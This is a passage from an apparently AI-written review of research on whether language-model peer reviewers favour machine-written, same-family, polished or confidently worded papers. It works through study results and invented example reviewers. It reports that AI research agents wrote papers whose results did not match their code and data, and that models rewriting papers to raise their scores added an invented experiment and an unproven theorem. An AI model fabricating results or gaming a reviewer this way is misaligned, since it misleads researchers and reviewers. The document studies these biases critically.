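Paraphrasing does not always make text more predictable, either. *MAGE* (2023), a study of how to detect machine-written text, found that the perplexity of human writing typically fell between those of different kinds of machine text, including paraphrases. Text directly from a model was more predictable than human writing, so at least one kind of paraphrase must have been less predictable. Researchers would therefore have to measure the perplexity of each paraphrase for each reviewer.

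#### Stated or hidden authorship

If a review form tells Alder 2 that a paper is its own, the recognition explanation predicts a score of 7.0, whoever wrote it. Naming the model may not have the same effect. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* put the author's name on each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places in a ranking of eight answers to 1.15. The judges may not have linked the names to themselves, or they may have done so and judged their own answers more strictly. A test of recognition should therefore use the words "your own paper" as well as model names.

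#### Newer versions

When Alder 2, the newer version, reviews Alder 1's paper, familiarity predicts a score of 6.8 and recognition predicts 6.2. Familiarity should fade as versions become less alike, but an older version isn't necessarily less familiar. If the developer trained Alder 2 on Alder 1's output, Alder 1's prose might be almost as predictable to Alder 2 as its own.

#### No preference training

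A model that has only been pretrained can assign probabilities to a paper's text but probably can't review it. The nearest practical comparison is to train a model to imitate example reviews, then compare its reviews before and after preference training. The example reviews should come from people, because reviews written by another model could pass on that model's preferences.

If the bonus for polish is just as large before preference training, then preference training did not cause it. This could happen, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour to the probabilities of the pretrained models they were built on. The differences also appeared in reward models trained for the study with controls for the source and amount of preference data. But the paper studied values, and a preference for polish may have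 a different origin.

#### Joint authorship

If Alder 2 wrote half of a paper and a person wrote the other half in unusual prose, Alder 2's average surprise would be about 2.2, and the familiarity explanation would predict a score of 6.4. Shared taste would predict 6.25 if the bonus is proportional to the machine-written share. Under the recognition explanation, the score is harder to predict, because the reviewer might decide it wrote the whole paper based on a few familiar sentences, or that it wrote none of it based on a few strange ones. Under the polish explanation, a person could write most of the paper without lowering its score, as long as a model polished the final draft.

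### What is different about manuscripts?

A model's own text may be predictable to it mainly when it can see the prompt, but a reviewer normally sees a manuscript without the instructions that its author model received. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested whether perplexity could identify a model's own summaries without the prompt. For Llama models, it did not consistently do better than chance. For Ministral 3 8B, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own, largely reversing the usual order. If familiarity determines scores, a reviewer like Ministral should prefer human papers to its own.

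Equations, tables and references would also reduce the familiarity bonus. The numbers in a results table are hard to predict, whichever model wrote the sentences around it. Suppose 30% of a paper's tokens are equally surprising whether the reviewer or another model wrote the paper, and the rest differ as before. The difference in average surprise between the reviewer's own paper and another model's would shrink from 0.6 to 0.42, and the bonus would shrink with it. Researchers could check this by measuring the perplexity of the prose separately.

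The effect of a paper's length is uncertain. A longer paper gives a model reviewer more evidence about its author, but longer texts did not help models recognise their own writing in Bai and colleagues' tests. A model can also use earlier pages to predict later ones, so an unfamiliar style may become less surprising as the model reads on.

Experiments on shorter texts have given mixed results on whether length increases self-preference. On code, Pombal and colleagues' ratio of undeserved passes rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.32 for the longest. On medical conversations it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on simple instructions there was no clear trend. Longer programs probably solve harder problems, so their bugs may be harder for the judge to find. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges showed less self-preference on unusually long answers to single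 questions but more on unusually long consultations. In both settings, judges generally ranked longer texts higher, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places. Models reviewing manuscripts could therefore reward length itself, although page limits would restrict this effect.

Academic conventions should make all the explanations harder to test. Scientists and models both write "we propose" and "our results suggest", so human-written papers may be nearly as predictable and polished as machine-written ones. A preference for machine text could therefore be large for product descriptions but small for papers, even if the cause is the same.

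People and models may also edit a manuscript over several rounds. If Alder 2 drafts a paper and Birch edits it, a reviewer that responds to familiarity should favour Birch, which chose the final wording. A reviewer that responds to the ideas or the structure of the argument should favour Alder 2. Studies that record only one author for each paper could not separate these effects, so researchers should keep every draft.

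Detailed scoring criteria may limit how much taste affects a score, but they probably won't remove the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* gave judges five criteria for medical answers, then repeated the test on 100 questions without criteria. Average self-preference was 1.22 places with the criteria and 1.26 without. In Pombal and colleagues' medical test, self-preference was slightly stronger on criteria that penalise faults than on those that reward merits. It also seemed much stronger on criteria about communication, though that estimate was very uncertain.

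Separate scores for each criterion could help identify the cause. If reviewers reward polish, the bonus should be largest for presentation. Familiarity and recognition give no clear reason to expect that pattern. Part of a bonus for presentation may be deserved, but a bonus for technical soundness would be harder to justify if the paraphrase had changed only the wording.

### What can a table of scores not tell apart?

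If a study includes only one model from each family, familiarity and recognition both predict that a reviewer will score its own papers highest. Adding a related model helps separate the two explanations, because only familiarity predicts that Alder 2 will also favor a paper by its relative Alder 1, unless Alder 2 mistakes the paper for its own. Researchers should also record each reviewer's perplexity on each paper and ask it, in a separate conversation, whether it wrote the paper. They can then test recognition by changing only the authorship label, which leaves the wording and its perplexity the same.

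**Own model and own family.** *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested two models from each of four families. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges from a family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The second figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so the study concluded that it could not separate a preference for the judge's own model from a preference for its family.

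The two averages together do give a rough answer. Let *x* be the number of places by which a judge favours its own answer, compared with judges from other families, and let *y* be the same figure for its relative's answer. One of the seven other judges is the relative, so

$$x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives an *x* of about 1.4 and a *y* of about 1.2, assuming that both averages weight the models equally. Most of the preference therefore seems to extend to the related model. That looks more like the gradual decline that familiarity predicts than a sudden jump for the judge's own text, although a preference shared within each family could also produce this pattern.

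**Familiarity and shared taste.** If the other reviewers' prose is almost as predictable to each of the three reviewers as its own, the tables for these two explanations will look nearly the same. Of the two, only familiarity predicts that, among machine-written papers, each reviewer will give higher scores to those it can predict best, as measured by perplexity.

Researchers could also predict which models should favour each other. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes cross-perplexity, a measure of how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to another. If familiarity is the cause, reviewers should give larger bonuses to models with which they have low cross-perplexity, even when different companies built them.

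The shared-taste and rewarded-features explanations can't be told apart when every machine paper is polished and every human paper is plain. To separate them, researchers could prepare polished and plain versions of both human and machine papers, keeping the content the same in each pair. Shared taste predicts that the machine papers will win in both styles, but if polish is the rewarded feature, the polished versions should win whoever wrote them. A preference for some other feature of machine prose could still look like shared taste, so researchers would also need to measure features such as length, hedging and jargon.

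If all three reviewers give machine papers an extra half point, they may share a taste for machine writing, or the papers may be better. Comparing the reviewers with one another can't distinguish these explanations, so an outside measure of quality is necessary. In *Play Favorites*, three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers, and their average rating served as that measure. Manuscripts would need expert raters who don't know who wrote each paper, and the experts' own preference for polished writing could still affect their ratings.

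**Familiarity and different rewards.** If developers reward their models for different features, a reviewer may favour its own papers for those features rather than for their predictability. To test this, researchers could add or remove a feature, such as lists, and compare the scores of versions that are equally predictable to the reviewer. A difference would suggest that the feature affected the score.

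These tests need many models as well as many papers. Żatuchin calculated how likely a study would be to detect a five-point premium for a model's own text when judges choose between human and machine versions. With five models and 200 choices for each pairing of author and judge, the chance is 66%. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 increases it to 85%, but using eight models with only 200 choices for each pairing increases it slightly more, to 86%. This is because adding models averages out the irregular differences between particular pairs of models, which remain however many choices each pair makes. The study should also include several models from each developer, to separate a reviewer's preference for its own papers from a preference for papers by its model family.

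## Do model reviewers score machine-written papers higher, and their own family's higher still?

In a simulated conference, a model reviewer accepted 78% of machine-written papers and 49% of human ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, collected 100 human submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and had two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek write 100 more papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. DeepSeek-R1 then played every part in the review, including three reviewers, the authors replying to them and a committee member summing up.

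The scores differed much less than the acceptance rates. Machine-written papers averaged 6.21 out of 10 and human papers 5.94. A paper needed a 6 to be accepted, and even the rejected papers that Li and colleagues later revised had averaged about 5.7. Because the scores clustered so close to the threshold, a shift of less than 0.3 points changed the verdict on many papers.

The machine-written papers also reported experiments that never took place. Running real ones would have taken too long, so the researchers had the models predict the results. The models could therefore make any method succeed, while the human authors had to report what they found. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't tell invented results from real ones, so it may have scored the machine-written papers higher for their results and not for their prose. Length is unlikely to explain the higher scores, since the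 machine-written papers were about 17% shorter.

To find out whether people shared the reviewer's preference, Li and colleagues asked 13 annotators with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 pairs of papers. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written what. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the machine-written one in ten, and called three ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. This doesn't establish that people preferred the human papers, but they clearly did not share the model's consistent preference for the machine-written ones.

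The researchers picked the 15 pairs, out of 100, in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead, 0.8 points on average. Those pairs also tend to contain the reviewer's largest mistakes, so we can't tell how often people would have disagreed with it over all 100. The researchers also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise their origin, which probably made those papers look worse.

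### Polished wording and critical topics

Li and colleagues then had a model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. When the model had rephrased 40% of a paper, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is nearly as large as the gap between machine-written and human-written papers in the main experiment.

The starting average of 5.69 was lower than the average for all the human papers. If the researchers chose these papers for their low scores, some would have scored higher in a second review even without changes. But scores rose with the share of the paper the model had polished, and chance would not produce that trend. The human checks did not cover the polished papers, so the polishing may also have made them clearer.

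Another part of the simulation suggests a smaller effect. DeepSeek-V3 revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews, and the human papers gained 0.36 points while the machine-written ones gained 0.30. If machine wording alone raised scores, the human papers should have gained noticeably more, because the machine-written papers already had that wording. But DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to keep each paper's style, so the revisions may not have changed the wording much.

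All the machine-written papers reached the acceptance threshold after at most two revisions by the model, but 5% of the human papers were still below it after five. The low-scoring human papers often dealt with risks, biases, attacks or the limits of existing methods. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts scored lower, whereas machine-written papers with more such words scored higher. The machine-written abstracts were positive in tone however many negative words they contained.

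Li and colleagues conclude that model reviewers undervalue critical research. The pattern resembles Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models mark down answers that express doubt. But the evidence from the rejected papers is weak. Real ICLR reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one, so the model reviewer's scores of around 5.6 were not obviously too low. The list of negative words also includes neutral technical terms such as "sparsity" and "sensitivity".

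### Research plans in physics

Research plans contain no results, so comparing them avoids the problem of invented experiments. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, compared one-page plans for eight projects. For each project, a researcher working on the topic wrote one plan, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. ChatGPT corrected the typing and grammar mistakes in the human plans. Four senior researchers, who all co-wrote the study, then rated the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same.

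| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers rated machine-written and human plans almost equally, at 3.51 and 3.52 on average. Claude rated the machine-written plans 0.88 points higher than the human ones, and ChatGPT 0.94 points higher. On average, both models preferred the machine-written plans in all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human plan in five. Eight projects is a small sample, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another, but the gap is large for a five-point scale. Similarly, in Laurito and colleagues' study, models chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than people did.

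The four separate ratings allow a rough test of the prediction that a bonus for polish would be largest for clarity. For each aspect, the table shows how many more points the machine-written plans received than the human plans:

| Aspect | Human reviewers | Average of the two models | Models' extra bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 0.08 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Choice of methods | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
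| Resources and tools | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The bonus was only slightly larger for clarity than for the other criteria. Good prose may have led the models to rate the science higher too, the halo effect that Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues described. The models may also have applied the scoring guide too literally. Under the guide, plans that named their datasets, software and computing needs earned top marks, and the machine-written plans tended to list these at length. The human reviewers complained that some of the listed tools were irrelevant. A reviewer that checks whether a plan names its tools, but not whether they suit the project, would reward such lists whoever wrote them.

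Both models also correctly identified every plan as human or machine-written. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the machine-written plans and 72% of the human ones. The models might have favoured the machine-written plans because they could tell which ones they were, even without recognising any plan as their own. When a version of the OpenAI reviewer rated all the plans before judging who had written them, the gap was still 1.01 points, but the reviewer may have noticed which plans were machine-written without being asked.

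Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, identified only 67% of the machine-written plans and had a smaller gap of 0.52 points. This fits the idea that models score text higher when they recognise it as machine-written, but one weaker model is little evidence. Chae and colleagues' label experiment suggests the opposite, because most of their judges lowered their scores when told that another language model had made a selection.

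### Machine-written papers with real experiments

Machine-written papers do not always score higher. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents that could run code and search the web carried out whole research projects. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117.

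The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript, scored these papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. The human papers averaged 5.42 out of 10 after the researchers adjusted for the conference's acceptance rate. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, Codex's 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24, so the machine-written papers scored about half a point lower overall.

This doesn't rule out a bonus for machine writing, because the papers were also worse. Zhang and colleagues inspected all 117 and concluded that none was good enough for a leading conference. If the tool added a bonus, it was too small to offset the weaknesses the tool detected. The tool also misses weaknesses. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics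 papers for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, and the same tool found 41% of the errors.

These results make the simulated conference harder to interpret. DeepSeek's papers had no real experiments that could fail, which may be why they scored better than human papers while the agents' papers did not. But invented results do not guarantee a high score, since Kimi Code's papers had the lowest average even though 77% of them reported results or methods that did not match the code and data. The comparison is also rough because the topics, authors and reviewers all differed.

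### Reviews at real conferences

At real conferences, people increasingly use language models to write both papers and reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They compared each text's vocabulary with samples of human and model writing to estimate how much of the text a model had written, and called it assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

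These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

| Paper | Unassisted review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Assisted reviews gave higher scores to all papers, but the increase seemed to be larger for assisted papers (0.63 points) than for unassisted ones (0.25 points). After adjusting for subject area, Sharma and colleagues estimated the difference between these increases at 0.376 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

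That comparison mixes different papers. For example, the assisted papers that received assisted reviews may have been better than those that did not. The researchers therefore compared ratings within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. Assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher than unassisted ones for assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for the others. The extra advantage for assisted papers fell to 0.096 points, with only weak evidence that it was above zero (*p* = 0.058).

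Sharma and colleagues attribute what remains to a general leniency towards weak papers in assisted reviews. They used one human review of each paper to measure its quality and compared the other reviews. When that human review rated a paper 3 or lower, assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unassisted ones. For better papers, the gap was close to zero. Assisted papers were more often weak, so they benefited more from this leniency even if no reviewer cared how they were written.

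The study's figures allow a rough check of this explanation. In its analysis by quality, about 52% of assisted papers and 28% of unassisted papers were in the weakest group. If assisted reviews add 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, the apparent extra kindness is

$$0.45 \times (0.52 - 0.28) \approx 0.11$$

That is enough to account for the 0.096 points that remained when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, but not for the original 0.376. The rest probably came from differences between the papers.

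One result fits this explanation less well. When the researchers compared different papers of similar quality, assisted reviews still seemed about 0.5 points more favorable to assisted papers in the two groups of middling quality. When they compared reviews of the same paper, the differences in those groups were 0.08 and −0.09 points, neither significant. The same-paper comparisons are more trustworthy, but the groups contained only 66 and 65 assisted papers.

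Among accepted ICLR papers, the estimated extra leniency was 0.134 points and not statistically significant. Its interval ran from −0.12 to 0.39, which includes the original estimate of 0.376, so this result does little to rule out an effect. Because acceptance depends on the ratings, looking only at accepted papers could also hide a bias that helped some of them get in.

### What the conference results can tell us about models

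A person who uses a model to write a review still chooses the rating. The person may have already formed an opinion of the paper and asked the model only to improve the English. In that case, even a strong bias in the model would not affect the score. The absence of a clear effect in these reviews is therefore reassuring about how people used models at these conferences, but weak evidence about how a model would rate papers by itself.

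The papers are also a weak test of a preference for machine-written text. People wrote most of the text in many assisted papers, and some unassisted papers probably contained a little machine text. With the half-point bonus from the invented shared-taste example, a paper with one fifth machine text would gain only 0.1 points, which the study could easily miss.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers without a human reviewer. For ICLR 2025, its ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.25 points for assisted papers and 1.62 points for unassisted papers. The 0.625-point difference was statistically significant and looks like extra leniency toward assisted papers.

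But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would also be further above the human ratings for assisted papers, because people rated those papers lower. Among accepted ICLR papers, which people rated about equally whether or not they were assisted, GPT-4o's extra leniency toward assisted papers was −0.04 points. It was also close to zero at NeurIPS and ICML, where nearly all the available papers were accepted.

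So GPT-4o did not noticeably favour papers that people had written with a model's help. The bonus of nearly a point in the physics study went to plans written entirely by models, which may explain the difference. GPT-4o also gave nearly every paper the same rating, which left little room for a preference to show. The conference study can't be used to test whether models favour their own family's writing, since it did not identify which model had helped with each paper or review.

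### Do reviewers favour their own family?

In the simulated conference, other reviewers favored DeepSeek's papers about as much as DeepSeek did. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite review the papers on three of the ten topics. GPT-4o scored the machine-written papers 0.18 points higher than the human ones, compared with 0.26 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.35 for Gemini. Familiarity and recognition both predict that DeepSeek would have the largest gap, but its gap was in the middle. With so few papers, these differences between reviewers could be due to chance, but the result suggests that most of the preference for machine-written papers was common to all three.

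The physics study found something similar. Liu and colleagues point out that both Claude and ChatGPT gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans. That alone would not exclude a same-family premium, because ChatGPT's plans might have been so good in the models' eyes that even a biased Claude put them first. The double subtraction used for the invented reviewers, which removes both leniency and quality, gives a better answer:

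$$D = (4.25 - 4.16) - (4.63 - 4.66) = 0.12$$

*D* is the sum of the two reviewers' premiums, so the average premium was about 0.06 points on the five-point scale. Both models gave machine-written plans a bonus about 15 times as large. However, if the four averages varied independently, *D* would have a standard error of about 0.33 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate premium. The reviewers were also newer versions than the models that wrote the plans, which could have weakened any bonus for familiarity.

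The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study provide a fuller test. Each of the three reviewed all 117 papers, including its own, which makes a complete table of authors and reviewers. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

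Scores depended most on how strict the reviewer was. Codex gave an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69. Kimi Code gave its own papers lower scores than it gave every other agent's, but still higher scores than any other agent gave them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect general strictness rather than self-favouring.

The table still shows some sign of self-preference. The agents gave their own papers an average of 4.50 and one another's papers 3.98. Both averages weight every agent equally as an author and as a reviewer, so differences in strictness and in overall paper quality cancel out. The remaining difference is 0.52 points, about a fifth of the gap between the strictest and the most lenient reviewer.

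Most of the premium comes from Codex. The double subtraction gives 1.6 points for Codex paired with Claude Code and 1.3 for Codex paired with Kimi Code, but only 0.2 for Claude Code paired with Kimi Code. Claude Code and Kimi Code both ranked Claude Code's papers first and Codex's second. Codex ranked its own papers first, a full point ahead of Claude Code's.

Codex may have had good reason to prefer its own papers. The reviewers could see each project's code and data, and their instructions told them to reject papers with fabricated results or references. Zhang and colleagues found that the reported results or methods did not match the code and data in 5% of Codex's papers, compared with 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A reviewer that followed those instructions strictly would rank Codex's papers first even if it ignored who wrote them. Each agent may also look for the same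 faults as a reviewer that it takes care to avoid as an author. The scores alone can't show whether an agent prefers its own papers for this reason or out of favouritism.

Three agents are also too few for a firm result. Żatuchin's pairing test has only six possible pairings here. The true pairing gives the highest average score, but that would happen one time in six if authorship made no difference. This part of the study included no human papers, so it can't show whether the three agents also share a preference for machine-written work.

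A family preference could also distort studies that use models to grade reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues had one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model judge whether each review had found the errors planted in a paper, and they tested whether it mattered if a judge and a reviewer came from the same family. All three judges agreed on 93.5% of the initial verdicts. A preference for one's own family would make the judges disagree, so it could have changed a judge's vote in at most 6.5% of cases overall, although the share might be higher for some reviewers. But these judges rated reviews, not papers, and whether a review mentions a particular error is much less a matter of taste than how good a manuscript is.

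## Does a change of wording alone change a model reviewer's score?

Most of the reviewing studies compared different papers, so differences in quality could explain part of their results. Rewriting a paper without changing its science avoids this problem. If a reviewer consistently scores one version higher, the wording must be the cause, and the kind of wording that raises scores is a clue to which explanation of the preference is right.

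In the formula for the invented reviewers, leniency cancels when reviewer *r* scores versions 1 and 2 of the same paper:

$$s_{r1}-s_{r2} = (q_1-q_2) + m(M_1-M_2) + f(F_{r1}-F_{r2}) + \lambda(R_{r1}-R_{r2}) + w(X_1-X_2)$$

If both versions are equally good, the first term is zero. If the same model wrote both, the bonus for machine authorship (*M*) also cancels and the bonus for recognition (*R*) nearly cancels, leaving familiarity (*F*) and rewarded features (*X*). If a human wrote the original and a machine rewrote it, all four bonuses can affect the difference in score.

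It is hard to change a paper's wording without changing its quality. A rewrite may explain a method better than the original, or claim more or less. This problem also affects earlier hints that wording matters, such as the higher scores Li and colleagues saw when a model rephrased human-written papers. Outside science, Mahbub and Feng weakened self-preference by replacing just two words.

### Papers rewritten for a higher score

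Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026 to get higher scores. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, although nobody had run new experiments. All three reviewers raised more scores than they lowered and gave larger increases to GPT-5.4's rewrites than to GPT-5.1's. The results were similar across four versions of the rewriting instructions.

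Baumann and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to style. The rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust". On average, a paper gained only 23 hedging words and about 10 emphatic ones.

The rewriting models also had an earlier AI review of each paper and tried to answer its criticisms, so they changed more than style. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem without a proof. Giving credit for such additions is a serious weakness in a reviewer, but a different one from preferring certain wording.

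No experts compared the originals and the rewrites blind, so we can't tell how much of the 0.45 points came from style, how much from clearer explanations and how much from invented content.

### Native-like English and confident English

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, controlled what changed much more tightly. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected, in four ways. Two versions differed in how native-like the English was. The more native-like version used a wider range of vocabulary and academic idiom, but both were grammatical and fit for publication. The other two differed in confidence, one with more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", and the other with more hedges, such as "may" and "likely".

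Six models reviewed the versions one at a time. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher overall rating. The rest were ties.

| Reviewer | Native-like | Non-native | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
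| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

Across all six reviewers combined, excluding ties, the native-like version beat the non-native one about 52% of the time, and the confident version beat the hedged one about 75% of the time. The amount of rewriting does not explain the difference, because the confident and hedged versions were rewritten less. Claude Opus 5 left 80% of the sentences unchanged in the confident versions and 72% in the hedged ones, compared with 57% in the native-like versions and 67% in the non-native ones.

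#### Does fluency itself earn a higher score?

Four of the model reviewers could detect the difference between the native-like and non-native versions, but under ordinary instructions it did not noticeably affect their ratings. To test whether reviewers could detect it, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told them to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then chose the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other, Claude 4.3 times, Gemma 2.9 times and Gemini 2.2 times. Qwen and GLM had no clear preference even with this instruction, so we can learn less from their results.

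The reviewers' comments did change, praising the presentation of the native-like versions more often and criticising it less often, each by 2 or 3 percentage points. Four of the six reviewers also tended to give these versions higher marks for clarity, while marks for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed, which is roughly how a fair reviewer should treat good English.

The result counts against the claim that fluency itself raises the overall score, at least when the English is already competent. It doesn't show how models treat clumsy writing, because neither version was clumsy. Human reviewers may be less fair than models about fluency. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment by Politzer-Ahles and others in which reviewers rated the same abstracts lower when the English was less native-like.

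#### Is confidence rewarded or hedging penalised?

All six model reviewers tended to give the confidently worded versions of papers higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence than the hedged versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied how native the English sounded, all six reviewers preferred confident non-native English to hedged native-like English, though the preference was statistically significant for only four.

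The originals help to show where the effect comes from. These are the average ratings:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher, by about 0.1 points. So the gap between confident and hedged versions seems to come mostly from a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions were also much further from normal academic writing, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, while the confident versions only raised the number of boosters from 1.9 to 3.2.

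The comparison with the originals is flawed, however, because the rewrites, as instructed, left out every mention of an appendix, while the originals presumably kept theirs. The reviewers never saw any appendices, but they may have given papers credit for saying that proofs or details were in one. This could be why Gemini scored all four kinds of rewrite at least half a point below the originals. The missing mentions would not affect comparisons between two rewrites.

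Macharla Vasu and colleagues also used word lists and simple rules to add or remove hedges and boosters, and tested the results on three reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores, while removing boosters lowered only Claude's. Adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered all three reviewers' scores, so awkward sentences may have caused part of the drop from both kinds of addition.

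#### Did the science stay the same?

The checks on content were automatic. The rewrites were almost identical in meaning to the originals, as measured by embeddings, and kept nearly all the technical vocabulary. On a separate measure of factual consistency, with a maximum of 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged versions 0.895. Ignoring the hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935.

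It remains unclear whether hedging changes only a paper's wording or also its content. "The method may improve accuracy" claims less than "the method improves accuracy". A reviewer can't rerun the experiments, so how sure the authors sound is some evidence of how solid their results are. In one sample passage, the original says the researchers "evaluate" something, while the hedged version says they "attempt to assess" it. A careful human reviewer might also mark that down, but the study did not have people review the rewrites. The penalty for hedging does resemble the one that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

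### Claims narrowed for an imagined reviewer

Authors increasingly ask chatbots to prepare their papers for review, and the chatbots may change the claims as well as the wording. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The study calls a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim and nothing in the material the model has supports doing so.

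When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the 12 models used more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had. When asked to make it hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra used 0.94 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.05 in Claude Opus 5.5's rewrites. It also softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 8%. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns in the request produced even more qualifications.

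In one case, a paper concluded that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified research more than other summaries did, and readability scores elsewhere in the paper supported this. GPT-6 Astra, which saw only one paragraph, wrote that the summaries' authorship and length did not establish that conclusion.

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scored two versions of each paragraph, both by the same model. One was only polished, and the other addressed concerns a reviewer might raise. The second version scored higher for all four writing models, by 0.69 to 1.29 points out of ten.

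Part of that increase was probably deserved. The reviewers were told to check whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, and some of the original claims were too strong. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary.

To measure the effect of the qualifications alone, Liao and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.7, delete them from 144 of the revised paragraphs without adding anything. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. However, the students examined 60 of these qualifications and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. Model reviewers may therefore give higher scores for qualifications that a careful reader would find redundant.

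This test doesn't fully hold content fixed either, because deleting a qualification makes a claim broader. The deletions also shortened the paragraphs by about a fifth, and where they removed the fewest words, the overall score fell by only 0.41 points. The students had read the whole paper, while the reviewers saw one paragraph, so a qualification the students found redundant may have been useful to the reviewers. Deleting only the redundant qualifications would be a better test.

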